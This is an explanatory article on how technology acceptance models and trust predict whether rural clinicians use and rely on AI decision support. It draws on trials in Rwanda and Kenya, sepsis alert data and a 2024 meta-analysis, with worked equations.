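# Technology acceptance models and rural clinicians' reliance on AI advice

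## AI advice in the rural clinic

Technology acceptance models are theories of why people adopt or reject a new tool, based on what they believe about it, above all whether it is useful and easy to use. Health researchers now apply these models to clinicians who get advice on diagnosis and treatment from artificial intelligence (AI).

Much of the hope for AI advice rests on rural care, where a nurse or family doctor often has no specialist nearby. *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (Henan government, 2025) describes China's national plan to bring AI-assisted diagnosis fully into primary care facilities by 2030. Installing these systems does not ensure that clinicians use them. Mu, Li and colleagues (2026), who are preparing a study of farming and herding districts in China, note in *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*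 that clinicians worldwide have taken up such systems far less than planners expected.

### Three kinds of decision support

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to advise the clinician, who still makes the decision. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace this software to the 1970s, when it was slow to use, connected poorly with other systems and was seldom used outside universities. Many of these systems now run inside the electronic medical record.

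Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives one condition that such software must meet under US law to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software must let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the intent is not for the clinician to "rely primarily" on it. This condition concerns the software's intended use and does not address how a tired clinician treats the recommendation late in the day.

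The simplest decision support uses fixed rules. People write medical knowledge as if-then statements, and the program checks them against the patient's data. For example, it warns a doctor who orders a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. A longer chain of rules can guide a whole consultation, as ePOCT+ does for sick children in Rwanda. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, tested it in 32 health centres in two largely rural districts, where nurses see the children. The nurse enters symptoms and findings on a tablet that also works offline. The algorithm guides the questions and examination, prompts a few quick tests if the findings warrant them, and proposes diagnoses and treatments, which the nurse can accept or override.

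When nurses completed the consultation in the application, 24.5% of children got antibiotics, compared with 70.5% in the centres that gave usual care. Children in the two groups recovered about as often. Including the consultations that nurses did not complete reduces the gap from 46 to 37 percentage points. The researchers did not assign the centres at random, so other differences between the centres may explain some of the gap.

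Rules cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down. They can also produce so many trivial warnings that clinicians dismiss the important ones too, a problem Sutton and colleagues call alert fatigue.

Other systems learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote, a distinction that AHRQ's *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a US government primer, also makes. These systems often produce a risk score. Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records, sells a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It produces a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four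 US health systems. When the alarm threshold was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

So a nurse who dismisses such an alert will usually be right. The alert is still informative, since a flagged patient was roughly three to eleven times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient in the same health system. The score also depends on tests. The researchers followed Epic's recommendation to discard scores from the first hour for any patient without a blood count, because those scores varied too much.

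Language models are the newest kind of AI used for clinical advice. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes older AI, which mostly classifies, predicts or recommends, from generative AI, which writes text. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model in a tool named AI Consult. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Although these are city clinics, their staffing is similar to that of rural clinics.

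*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) recounts that Penda's clinics first had decision trees in their medical record. These had a large effect on care but could not cover the variety of problems patients brought in. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback when a clinician asked for it. Care improved somewhat, but Penda wanted more clinicians to use the tool, so the next version checked their notes in the background and interrupted only at key points. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinician told a reporter that without AI Consult she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist.

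In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. However, expert reviewers rated clinical notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool.

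### Who gets the advice

The person reading AI advice in a rural clinic may be a village doctor in China, a nurse in Rwanda or a family physician in Saskatchewan. In Kentucky it could in principle be a community health worker, a local person who links neighbours to health services and helps them keep to a treatment plan. In a small hospital it may be whoever is covering the emergency department.

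The mix of health workers is different outside cities because the gap with metropolitan areas tends to be wider for jobs that require more training. AJMC's *Every Health Care Occupation Is Scarcer in Rural America* (2026) reports that, in US survey data from 2019 to 2023, nonmetropolitan areas had about a third as many physicians per capita as metropolitan areas, 57% as many advanced practice nurses and 82% as many nursing assistants.

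Family physicians, by contrast, are more common per person in rural areas than in urban ones. *Rethinking Rural Health*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports 37 per 100,000 rural residents, compared with 31 in urban areas. But the rural figure is an average. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *The State of Rural Primary Care in the United States*, 45% of rural counties have five or fewer primary care physicians, and 199 counties have none.

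The shortage of specialists is clearer. WWAMI Rural Health Research Center's *Research Alert* (2025) reports 2.6 cardiologists per 100,000 people in the rural United States, compared with 7.3 in urban areas, and 1.1 neurologists per 100,000, compared with 4.1. When the centre asked leaders of rural health systems how their patients see a specialist, they most often mentioned visits by a specialist from time to time, followed by referral to a larger town.

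Tests are scarce too, though how scarce depends on the country. *Rural Emergency 360°*, a study of 26 rural emergency departments in Québec, found that in 2016–17 all of them had a basic laboratory, 62% had a CT scanner and 8% had an MRI scanner.

Care also changes when a site has equipment but lacks specialist staff. One doctor there described using CT for suspected appendicitis because no radiologist was on site, although ultrasound would have been the better test. *Primary healthcare system readiness for the prevention and management of non-communicable diseases* reports that 43% of primary care facilities in Nepal had a blood glucose meter but only 29% had test strips, so some had a meter they could not use.

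This matters for software because its advice often relies on a test result or recommends a test. The Rwandan trial supplied the equipment for the haemoglobin test, inflammation test and oxygen reading that ePOCT+ uses. Health centres there did not normally offer these to children, so the fall in antibiotic use was due to the algorithm and the equipment together.

Rural patients may also be far from the treatment they need. In a city hospital, the room where doctors can open a blocked heart artery may be a few floors away. *Expedited Care for a Patient With Uncertain Myocardial Infarction Using Point-of-Care Ultrasound* describes a patient at a small rural US hospital where staff suspected such a blockage from an ultrasound and an ECG, and gave her a drug to dissolve the clot. She still reached that room only about six and a half hours after she first arrived, though she recovered well.

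Thin staffing also makes AI advice harder to check. In *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First*, an opinion piece on Chinese health care, Wang (2026) argues that physicians can oversee AI only if they have the time, information and authority to question its output. A clinician working alone with a full waiting room and no laboratory is short of at least time and information.

### How common AI is in medical practice

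In an early 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 US physicians, 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. The rise is steep, even allowing for a slightly longer list of uses in the latest questionnaire. These figures are a better comparison than the AMA's headline rise from 38% to 81%, because the 81% also includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which uses their practice offered. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) labels the 81% "awareness or use", but the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presents it as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices.

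The most common use of AI among the surveyed physicians, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A physician who reads a summary of the research on chest pain still has to apply it to the patient in the room. Decision support does that step for the physician, so a mistake in it directly affects a patient. Physicians can also use a literature tool as decision support by typing in a patient's details and asking what to do, but the survey does not measure how often that happens. It relies on physicians' own reports, gives no separate figures for rural practice, and leaves out the nurses and health workers who provide much of rural care.

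### Two opposite errors

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a rural clinic with chest tightness. The nurse on duty can take a heart tracing but has no laboratory, and the nearest hospital is two hours away. The tracing looks normal and the nurse suspects heartburn. The clinic's software advises sending the woman to hospital.

Suppose a woman with chest pain is having a heart attack. The nurse has seen the AI give the same advice for every patient with chest pain that month, so she ignores it, gives the woman an antacid and sends her home. This is underreliance, because the advice was right and would have corrected the nurse's error.

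Now suppose the software instead rates the risk as low and suggests treatment for heartburn. This time the woman is pale and sweating, and the nurse would have called an ambulance on her own judgement. Because of the low score, she puts her doubts aside and sends the woman home, which is an example of overreliance. The harm is the same in both versions, but the remedies conflict, because simply making the nurse readier to follow the software would make that harm less likely in the first version and more likely in the second.

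Both errors are easy to make with real chest pain. Doctors confirm or exclude a heart attack with a blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. No decision tool can exclude one without that test, according to *New pathways with high-sensitivity cardiac troponin testing at the point of care*, so a nurse who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the low score. But transfers from remote areas can be long and costly, according to *Cardiac troponin at the point of care*. Only about 1 in 10 of the patients in question turn out to have a heart attack or another condition that needs urgent treatment, so most cautious advice will look like a false alarm afterwards, even when it was sound given what anyone knew at the time.

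A nurse's acceptance of AI software, her trust in it and her reliance on it are distinct. Acceptance is her willingness to use the software, which researchers usually measure by asking whether she intends to use it. Trust is her attitude that it will help when she is unsure and something is at stake. Reliance is acting on its advice for a particular patient. A nurse may open the program every day because her manager insists, yet believe little of what it shows. Another may trust its advice to transfer a patient but be unable to act on it because the ambulance is out.

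The Kenyan trial shows that clinicians can use an AI tool without relying on its advice, a difference that a count of how often the tool was running would not have revealed. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, its most serious warnings. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officers' decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. However, the experts worked from records, while the officers saw the patients, so some of those decisions may have been better than they looked.

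Two questions remain about rural care. The first is why rural clinicians use AI advice less than urban clinicians do, and in particular whether they distrust it or work in places where it is hard to use. The second is whether the beliefs that lead clinicians to accept AI advice also help them recognize when it is wrong.

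## How the technology acceptance model and its successors work

Fred Davis devised the technology acceptance model (TAM) as a doctoral student in management at MIT, without clinicians in mind. Companies often learned whether staff would use a new computer system only after paying for it. In *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, Davis (1985) proposed a cheaper test, which was to show people a prototype briefly and then measure how motivated they were to use it in their jobs. The thesis deals with systems that people use "at their own discretion". That description fits a charting program in a 1985 office better than software that a health ministry installs in every clinic.

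### From features to use

In TAM, the features of a system shape two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that using the system will improve one's work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will take little effort. These beliefs shape the intention to use the system, which leads to use.

Ease of use also makes a system more useful. Davis reasoned that people who spend part of their working day operating a system get more done overall if that part goes faster. For example, a nurse who can enter a child's symptoms in one minute instead of four has three more minutes to spend with the child.

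Four equations express these steps:

$$PEOU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i X_i + \varepsilon_1$$

$$PU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i X_i + c \cdot PEOU + \varepsilon_2$$

$$BI = d_1 \cdot PU + d_2 \cdot PEOU + \varepsilon_3$$

$$USE = k \cdot BI + \varepsilon_4$$

PEOU is perceived ease of use, PU is perceived usefulness, BI is behavioural intention (the intention to use the system) and USE is actual use on the job. Each X is a design feature, scored 1 if the system has it and 0 if not. The letters a, b, c, d and k are weights that researchers estimate from data, and each ε is what its equation leaves unexplained. The 1985 version had attitude, meaning how good or bad a person feels about using the system, in place of intention. Later versions dropped attitude because PEOU and PU predicted intention well enough without it.

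Davis separated perceived usefulness from perceived ease of use because a feature can raise one and lower the other. For example, if a diagnostic program starts asking for ten more findings per patient, its advice may improve, but each consultation may take longer. A single score combining both beliefs could then stay the same.

Researchers measure the beliefs with questionnaires, usually on a seven-point scale from disagreement to agreement. An item for usefulness is "Using the system would improve my job performance." One for ease is "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me."

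In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) fitted TAM, with an added term for social pressure, to data from 119 employees in two firms where use of a new system was voluntary. Just after training, the weights on usefulness and ease were 0.55 and 0.22. If two employees differed only in that one rated usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicted that this employee's intention to use the system would be 0.55 standard deviations higher. Three months later, the weight on usefulness was 0.61, and the weight on ease had fallen to 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

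Ease still affects intention at that point, through usefulness. Its total effect on intention is d₂ + c·d₁. If c is 0.3, close to the correlation between the two beliefs in that research, the total effect falls from about 0.39 after training to about 0.23 three months later. About four fifths of the later effect passes through usefulness.

### Roots in the psychology of intention

Davis built TAM on the theory of reasoned action, a general account of behaviour by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. According to this theory, people do what they intend to do, and their intention depends on two things:

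$$BI = w_1 A + w_2 SN$$

A is the person's attitude toward the behaviour. SN is the subjective norm, the person's impression of whether people who matter to them think they should do it. The weights vary by situation.

In the theory, a person's attitude is the sum of the consequences they expect, each weighted by how likely they think it is and how good or bad it would be. For example, a nurse might think a program has an 80% chance of shortening her consultations, which she values at +2, and a 50% chance of making patients doubt her, which she values at −3. Her attitude score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.1, so she is almost indifferent. The subjective norm is a similar sum over people, such as her manager and colleagues, in which what she thinks each one wants is multiplied by how inclined she is to go along with it.

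The theory does not specify which consequences matter. Fishbein and Ajzen advised researchers to ask a sample of people and keep the five to nine most common answers. Davis skipped this step and used the same two beliefs for every system. He also left out the subjective norm. These changes made TAM quick to apply and its results comparable across systems, but a TAM questionnaire cannot detect the nurse's worry about her patients' confidence unless that worry lowers her rating of usefulness.

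Fishbein and Ajzen also described when intentions predict behaviour poorly, such as when a long delay gives people time to change their minds or when people lack the ability or resources to do what they intend. Ajzen later accounted for this lack of control in the theory of planned behaviour, which adds perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of how easy or hard the behaviour is for them given their skills and circumstances. In this theory, control affects both the intention and the behaviour.

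Mathieson (1991), in *Predicting User Intentions*, compared TAM with the theory of planned behaviour and found that TAM predicted intention slightly better and was easier to apply. But TAM gave only very general information about users' opinions of a system, while the theory of planned behaviour gave more specific information that developers could use. For a rural clinic, knowing that nurses rate a program 3 out of 7 for usefulness is less helpful than knowing that it asks for a blood test they cannot do.

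### The tests of 1989

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed a six-item scale for each belief and tested the scales on 152 users of four programs. In the first study, 112 people at an IBM laboratory in Toronto answered questions about an email system and a file editor. In the second, 40 business students tried two graphics programs.

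Ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much the IBM staff said they used the programs, and 0.85 with how much the students predicted they would. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. These are strong results, especially for usefulness, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. But both studies relied on self-reports, and the 0.85 only relates students' opinions of an unfamiliar program to their own predictions of how much they would use it.

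A second 1989 study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw), followed 107 students for 14 weeks. The researchers gave the students a one-hour introduction to a word processor and asked whether they intended to use it. Those intentions had a correlation of 0.35 with use 14 weeks later. When the researchers asked again at the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation was 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the early intentions accounted for about 12% of the variation in use and the later ones for about 40%. A manager who surveys clinicians after a demonstration is measuring early intentions.

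Subjective norms had no effect on the students' intentions, which supported Davis's decision to leave them out, but these students were free to choose whether to use a word processor.

### UTAUT and the 70% figure

In 2003, Venkatesh and colleagues, including Davis, compared eight competing models of technology acceptance and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four predictors. Performance expectancy corresponds to perceived usefulness in TAM, and effort expectancy to perceived ease of use. Social influence is close to the subjective norm. Facilitating conditions are the equipment, training, staff and technical help that a user believes are available.

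The first three predict intention. Intention and facilitating conditions both predict use directly. The strength of these effects depends on gender, age, experience with the system, and whether use is voluntary.

| Predictor | Sample item | Predicts | Stronger effect for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | "I would find the system useful in my job." | Intention | Men and younger workers |
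| Effort expectancy | "I would find the system easy to use." | Intention | Women, older workers and people new to the system |
| Social influence | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system." | Intention | Women, older workers and people new to the system, where use is mandatory |
| Facilitating conditions | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." | Use | Older workers with more experience of the system |

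Later papers often repeat that UTAUT explains 70% of the variation in intention and 50% of the variation in use. *Promoting Healthcare Workers' Adoption Intention of Artificial-Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis and Treatment*, a survey by Cheng, Li and Xu (2022) of 343 dental workers in China, is one example. The figures are real, but they depend heavily on how the researchers analysed their data.

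The first test covered 215 employees in four organisations that were each introducing a new system. Use was voluntary at an entertainment company and a telecommunications company, and required at a bank and a public agency. Employees filled in questionnaires after training and again one and three months later, and the computers logged how long each person used the system over six months.

UTAUT's direct effects alone explained between 35% and 38% of the variation in intention in each of the three rounds. Adding the moderators raised this to about 46%. The researchers then pooled the rounds, giving 645 observations from 215 people, and added experience as a further moderator. The pooled equation has 41 terms, 33 of them combinations such as age × gender × effort expectancy. It explained 69% of the variation, after adjustment for the number of terms. A second test, on 133 employees in two more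 organisations, gave 70%. Without the combinations, the pooled equations explained only 27% and 30%.

Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledged that pooling has a drawback, because three answers from one person are not independent. For a clinic that surveys its staff once and looks only at the four predictors, 35% to 40% is a fairer expectation than 70%.

The figure for use holds up better. The pooled equations explained 47% and 48% of the variation in logged use after adjustment, and 36% to 37% without the combinations. Use was measured from computer records, so the measure does not depend on people's memory or their wish to look cooperative.

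### Clinicians before AI

Health researchers took up TAM well before AI advice reached clinics. Holden and Karsh (2010), in *The Technology Acceptance Model: Its Past and Its Future in Health Care*, reviewed more than 20 studies of clinicians using health software, based on 16 sets of data. The studies consistently linked usefulness to intention or use, but only some linked ease of use to intention. Several other links in the model had rarely been tested.

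So usefulness mattered for clinicians much as it did for office workers, but ease of use was a less reliable predictor. One possible reason is that the direct effect of ease fades with experience, and the studies included clinicians at different stages. Holden and Karsh recommended adapting TAM to health care by first asking clinicians which beliefs matter to them, a step in Fishbein and Ajzen's method that Davis had left out.

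*The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko, 2026) covers a much wider range of tools. It reviews 65 studies of general practitioners, published from 2014 to 2024, and classifies their results on each part of TAM as positive, mixed or negative. Perceived usefulness was positive in 56 studies, while perceived ease of use was positive in none and negative in 43. Yet 63 studies reported that doctors used the tools. The reviewers concluded that doctors use digital tools because they have to, not because they find them easy.

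TAM can accommodate part of this pattern because it gives usefulness more weight than ease of use. It accounts less well for compulsory use, since a doctor whose practice keeps only electronic records will use them whatever she believes about them. Such use is therefore weak evidence that doctors have accepted the tools.

Only seven of the 65 studies were about AI or clinical decision support, so the near-universal use was mostly of other technology, such as video consultations and patient portals. Where doctors had more choice, use was much lower. One of the studies found that 20% of about 1,000 British general practitioners used generative AI, though that figure is now out of date. In a Swedish study of telemedicine, intention to use it was high, but only 11% of participants used it regularly.

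### Objections and replies

Two critiques from 2007 are still relevant to AI advice. In *Quo Vadis, TAM?*, Benbasat and Barki complained that many studies had confirmed that usefulness matters, but very few had examined what makes a system useful. A hospital can do little with the finding that its doctors reject a program because they consider it useless.

TAM's first two equations do include the features of a system. But if a study compares two programs, a single X, set to 0 for one and 1 for the other, represents every difference between them. The study can then show which program people find more useful, but not why.

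TAM2 is a better reply to the objection. Venkatesh and Davis (2000) tested this extension in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* on 156 people using four systems. TAM2 explains perceived usefulness by social influence and by people's judgements about the system, such as whether it is relevant to their job and whether its output is good. This partly answers the objection, but it leaves open what a designer should change to make a nurse think the output is good.

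Richard Bagozzi, who had worked with Davis on the word processor study, was equally critical. In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007), he argued that TAM is too simple, and that researchers had responded by adding variables without a theory to connect them. He cited UTAUT, which uses 41 terms to predict intention. He also objected to treating intention as if it led straight to use, because people plan, meet obstacles and reconsider along the way, and they often act as members of a group.

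UTAUT's defenders can answer that it has only four core predictors and that one of them, facilitating conditions, covers many of the obstacles. But Bagozzi's own study with Davis found a low correlation between early intentions and later use, which supports his point about the gap between the two, as does the Swedish telemedicine study.

Another difficulty is that Davis designed TAM for people who decide for themselves whether to use a system, but in health care a manager or a ministry often buys the software and requires staff to use it. UTAUT partly addresses this by including voluntariness. Venkatesh and colleagues found that social influence affected intention only where use was mandatory, and then mainly in the early months. They also found that intention predicted logged use about as well in mandatory settings as in voluntary ones, so people evidently vary in how much they use a system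 even when they have to use it.

However, their measure of use was time spent in the system, which is ambiguous when use is compulsory. A nurse who struggles with a program may spend longer in it than a colleague who finishes quickly, and would count as the heavier user. UTAUT also has no term for the manager's decision to buy the software, which has to happen before any clinician can use it.

Automatic advice weakens the assumption further. When Penda Health's clinicians had to request feedback from AI Consult, each request was a choice of the kind TAM describes. When a program runs automatically, as the later version did, the clinician's main remaining choice is whether to act on its advice.

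### What the models predict for a rural clinician

Neither TAM nor UTAUT includes rural location as a variable. In these models, remoteness can affect use only through the variables they include, such as a nurse's beliefs or the support available to her. UTAUT therefore predicts the same use for a village nurse and a city nurse who have the same beliefs, support, experience, age and gender, and are equally free to refuse the system.

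Perceived usefulness should have the most influence on whether rural clinicians intend to use AI advice. A nurse with no specialist nearby may value a second opinion more than a doctor who can call a cardiologist does, and if so, the models predict that she will have a stronger intention to use the software. But if it keeps recommending scans that the nearest hospital cannot perform, she may find it less useful, and the models would then predict a weaker intention. They do not predict how useful she will find it.

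Ease of use should matter most in the first weeks. After that, a clumsy program should lose users mainly because the time it takes makes it less useful. If the health authority requires the program, the opinions of a nurse's manager and colleagues should at first also affect her intention to use it, then matter less as she forms her own view.

The most distinctive prediction for rural care concerns facilitating conditions, which in UTAUT affect use without affecting intention. A clinic with an unreliable connection and no technical help could therefore have staff who fully intend to use the software but seldom do. If distrust were the obstacle, their intention to use it should be low. A survey that measures both intention and use can help distinguish distrust from poor facilitating conditions.

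Many surveys cannot do this because they measure only intention. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, added trust to UTAUT but left out facilitating conditions, reasoning that these affect behaviour and their study was about intention. That choice follows from the theory, but it removes the predictor that best describes a poorly equipped clinic.

The evidence for this predictor is also weaker than its place in the model suggests. Venkatesh and colleagues found that facilitating conditions affected use only among older workers with more experience. All their participants worked in organisations that had just installed a system and trained staff to use it. Support probably varied much less among them than it does between a city hospital and a remote health post, so the study could have missed its effect.

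All these predictions have use as their outcome. Suppose two nurses open a diagnostic program for every patient. One follows all of its advice, including wrong advice, while the other follows only the good advice. If the program logs the same hours for both, they have the same value for USE, so the equations cannot distinguish them.

Performance expectancy is a user's belief about performance, not a measure of it, and output quality in TAM2 is likewise the user's own rating. A nurse who wrongly thinks a program is excellent therefore gets the same score as one who rightly thinks so, and the models predict the same intention to use it for both.

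Davis wrote that he was setting aside the relationship between use and performance for the moment, since a system cannot improve anyone's work if nobody uses it. This was a reasonable place to start for a word processor, because people can usually see whether it has printed the letter they wrote. But a nurse who follows advice to treat chest pain as heartburn may not find out for days, or ever, whether the advice was right.

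## Trust as a predictor of the intention to use clinical AI

A nurse who cannot check whether advice is right has to decide how much to trust it. Neither TAM nor UTAUT includes trust, so researchers who study clinical AI have added it. In some studies, trust predicts the intention to use AI better than any belief in the original models, but in others it hardly predicts it at all.

### Kinds of trust

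Acceptance research took its idea of trust from studies of how people trust each other. People tend to trust a colleague who is competent, well-meaning and honest. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight (2008) examined these qualities alongside functionality, helpfulness and reliability, which suit a machine better. In *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) then defined beliefs about these qualities and developed questionnaires to measure them.

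For a diagnostic program, functionality means it can do the task, such as telling pneumonia from a cold. Helpfulness means it gives effective help when the clinician needs it. Reliability, which some studies call integrity, means it works consistently without failing.

A clinician can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Zhu, Huo and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a hospital in Gansu, China's poorest province, for *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Several worried that AI would be useless in a power cut or network failure. The year before, a construction crew had cut the hospital's optical fibre, and staff could not prescribe medicine or look up patients' registrations. That experience lowered their trust in AI, although it was unrelated to whether an AI diagnosis would be correct.

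Trust also depends on when researchers measure it. Initial trust is a person's judgement of a system before using it, and knowledge-based trust develops through use. *Determinants of Intention to Use Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnosis Support System* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured initial trust in a survey of 211 medical students in Vietnam, who were unlikely to have used such a system. Students trusted AI more if they thought that people important to them favoured it. Expected usefulness made no significant difference to their trust. With no experience of their own, the students seem to have relied on other people's opinions.

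Experience with AI can lower trust as well as raise it. In *Is accuracy enough?*, a Norwegian survey by Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), some hospital staff wrote that working with a poor AI system had reduced their trust in AI decision support generally.

### What a trust question measures

Trust overlaps with perceived usefulness, but the two can differ. A nurse may trust a program that reads heart tracings and still find it useless because her clinic has no machine to record them. She may also find a program useful without trusting it much, if its suggestions remind her to consider diagnoses she would have missed.

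Perceived risk is the expectation that using the system could do harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis, a data leak or a lawsuit. It is not simply the opposite of trust, because a doctor may think a program is excellent and still worry about who will be liable when it makes a mistake.

Questionnaires do not always separate trust from usefulness. One item for initial trust in the Vietnamese survey was "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service," but accuracy is a large part of what makes a diagnostic program useful. However, the students' trust and usefulness scores had a correlation of only 0.49, so they did not treat the two sets of questions as the same.

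A bigger problem is the phrase "completely accurate". Trust matters when the outcome is uncertain, but a person who believes that a program is never wrong sees no uncertainty. The belief is also false for any real diagnostic system. For example, most of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model did not have sepsis. A doctor who knew this would have to disagree with the item, even if she found the alerts worth having. She could therefore get a lower trust score than a doctor who knew nothing about the model and agreed strongly.

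The highest scores on this item therefore measure credulity, although some respondents may take "completely accurate" to mean "very accurate". Another study used a better item, "I trust that recommendations from the AI-powered care pathway are reliable", which a clinician can agree with without believing that the system is perfect. Reviews that combine studies treat answers to both items as measures of trust.

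### The 2024 meta-analysis

Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 17 studies in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. The studies included 18 separate samples totaling 3,871 health workers and medical students. Eleven took place in Asia and only one in the United States.

The researchers calculated how strongly each belief correlates with the intention to use AI decision support. They then entered several beliefs into one equation to estimate the weight of each with the others held constant.

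| Predictor | Samples | Correlation with intention | Weight, UTAUT predictors only | Weight, with trust and risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0.73 | not included | 0.42 |
| Performance expectancy | 16 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Social influence | 15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Effort expectancy | 15 | 0.55 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | −0.21 | not included | −0.05 |
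| Variation in intention explained | | | 50% | 60% |

The researchers corrected the correlations for measurement error, which makes relationships look weaker than they are. The corrected values estimate what the correlations would be if every questionnaire scale were perfectly consistent. Before this correction, the correlation for trust was 0.66.

Trust has the highest correlation with the intention to use clinical AI, but its lead is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval (0.63 to 0.82) overlaps with the interval for performance expectancy (0.59 to 0.73). The correlation for trust also seems to vary between settings.

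Trust has a clearer advantage in the combined equation, where it accounts for a third of the explained variation. Perceived risk accounts for less than 2%, so almost all of the increase in explained variation, from 50% to 60%, comes from trust. When the researchers added attitude and perceived risk instead, the equation explained only 51%. The weak correlation between perceived risk and intention (−0.21) also supports treating risk as separate from trust, because if perceived risk were merely distrust, the correlation should be close to −0.73.

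Two results conflict with UTAUT. Gender did not change the effect of any predictor the researchers could test, and social influence mattered less to older clinicians, whereas UTAUT predicts it matters more to them. The age result comes from only four samples.

The result for facilitating conditions is more relevant to rural care. UTAUT links poor support to lower use but not to lower intention, yet Dingel and colleagues found that clinicians who reported poor support also had lower intentions. A further analysis suggested that this is partly because poor support makes a system seem less useful and harder to use. A rural clinician's low intention could therefore reflect distrust, poor support or both, and a survey has to measure trust and support separately to distinguish them.

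### Why ease of use has a negative weight

Effort expectancy has a correlation of 0.55 with intention, but its weight is −0.06 once trust and risk are in the equation. The figures differ because the correlation compares clinicians who find AI easy to use with those who find it hard, whatever their other ratings, while the weight is for clinicians who give the same ratings for trust, support and everything else in the equation.

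With only two predictors, ease of use and trust, the weight on ease is:

$$\beta_E = \frac{r_{EI} - r_{TI} \cdot r_{ET}}{1 - r_{ET}^2}$$

Here r is a correlation, E is ease of use, T is trust and I is intention. The numerator is the correlation between ease and intention, minus the part that trust can account for. With the figures from the meta-analysis, the numerator equals 0.55 − 0.73 × r_ET, which is negative if the correlation between ease and trust is above about 0.75. If that correlation were 0.8, the weight on ease would be −0.09.

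The real overlap is probably smaller. In the Vietnamese survey, the correlation between ease and trust was 0.56, which would give ease a positive weight of about 0.21. Trust alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change of sign, but several overlapping predictors together can. In the meta-analysis, the weight on ease stayed positive in every equation that included only one of trust and facilitating conditions, and was negative only in the two that included both.

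The weight of −0.06 for ease of use is close to zero, and the correlations behind it come from different sets of samples, so a few more studies could make it positive again. It does not show that easy-to-use software puts clinicians off. Ease of use may also increase intention by making clinicians trust the system more, an effect that would appear under trust in the equation.

### A worked prediction

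The last column of the table gives this equation:

$$BI = 0.42\,T + 0.32\,FC + 0.18\,PE + 0.09\,SI - 0.06\,EE - 0.05\,PR$$

BI is the intention to use the system, T is trust, FC is facilitating conditions, PE is performance expectancy, SI is social influence, EE is effort expectancy and PR is perceived risk. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average.

Take a clinician whose rating of facilitating conditions is one standard deviation below average, perhaps because her clinic has a poor connection and no technical help. Her trust is half a standard deviation below average, and her other ratings are average. Her predicted intention is:

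$$0.32 \times (-1) + 0.42 \times (-0.5) = -0.32 - 0.21 = -0.53$$

In the Vietnamese survey, intention averaged 3.4 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The clinician's predicted score on that scale would be about 2.9. Poor conditions account for about 60% of the shortfall because she is further below average on conditions than on trust, even though trust has the larger weight.

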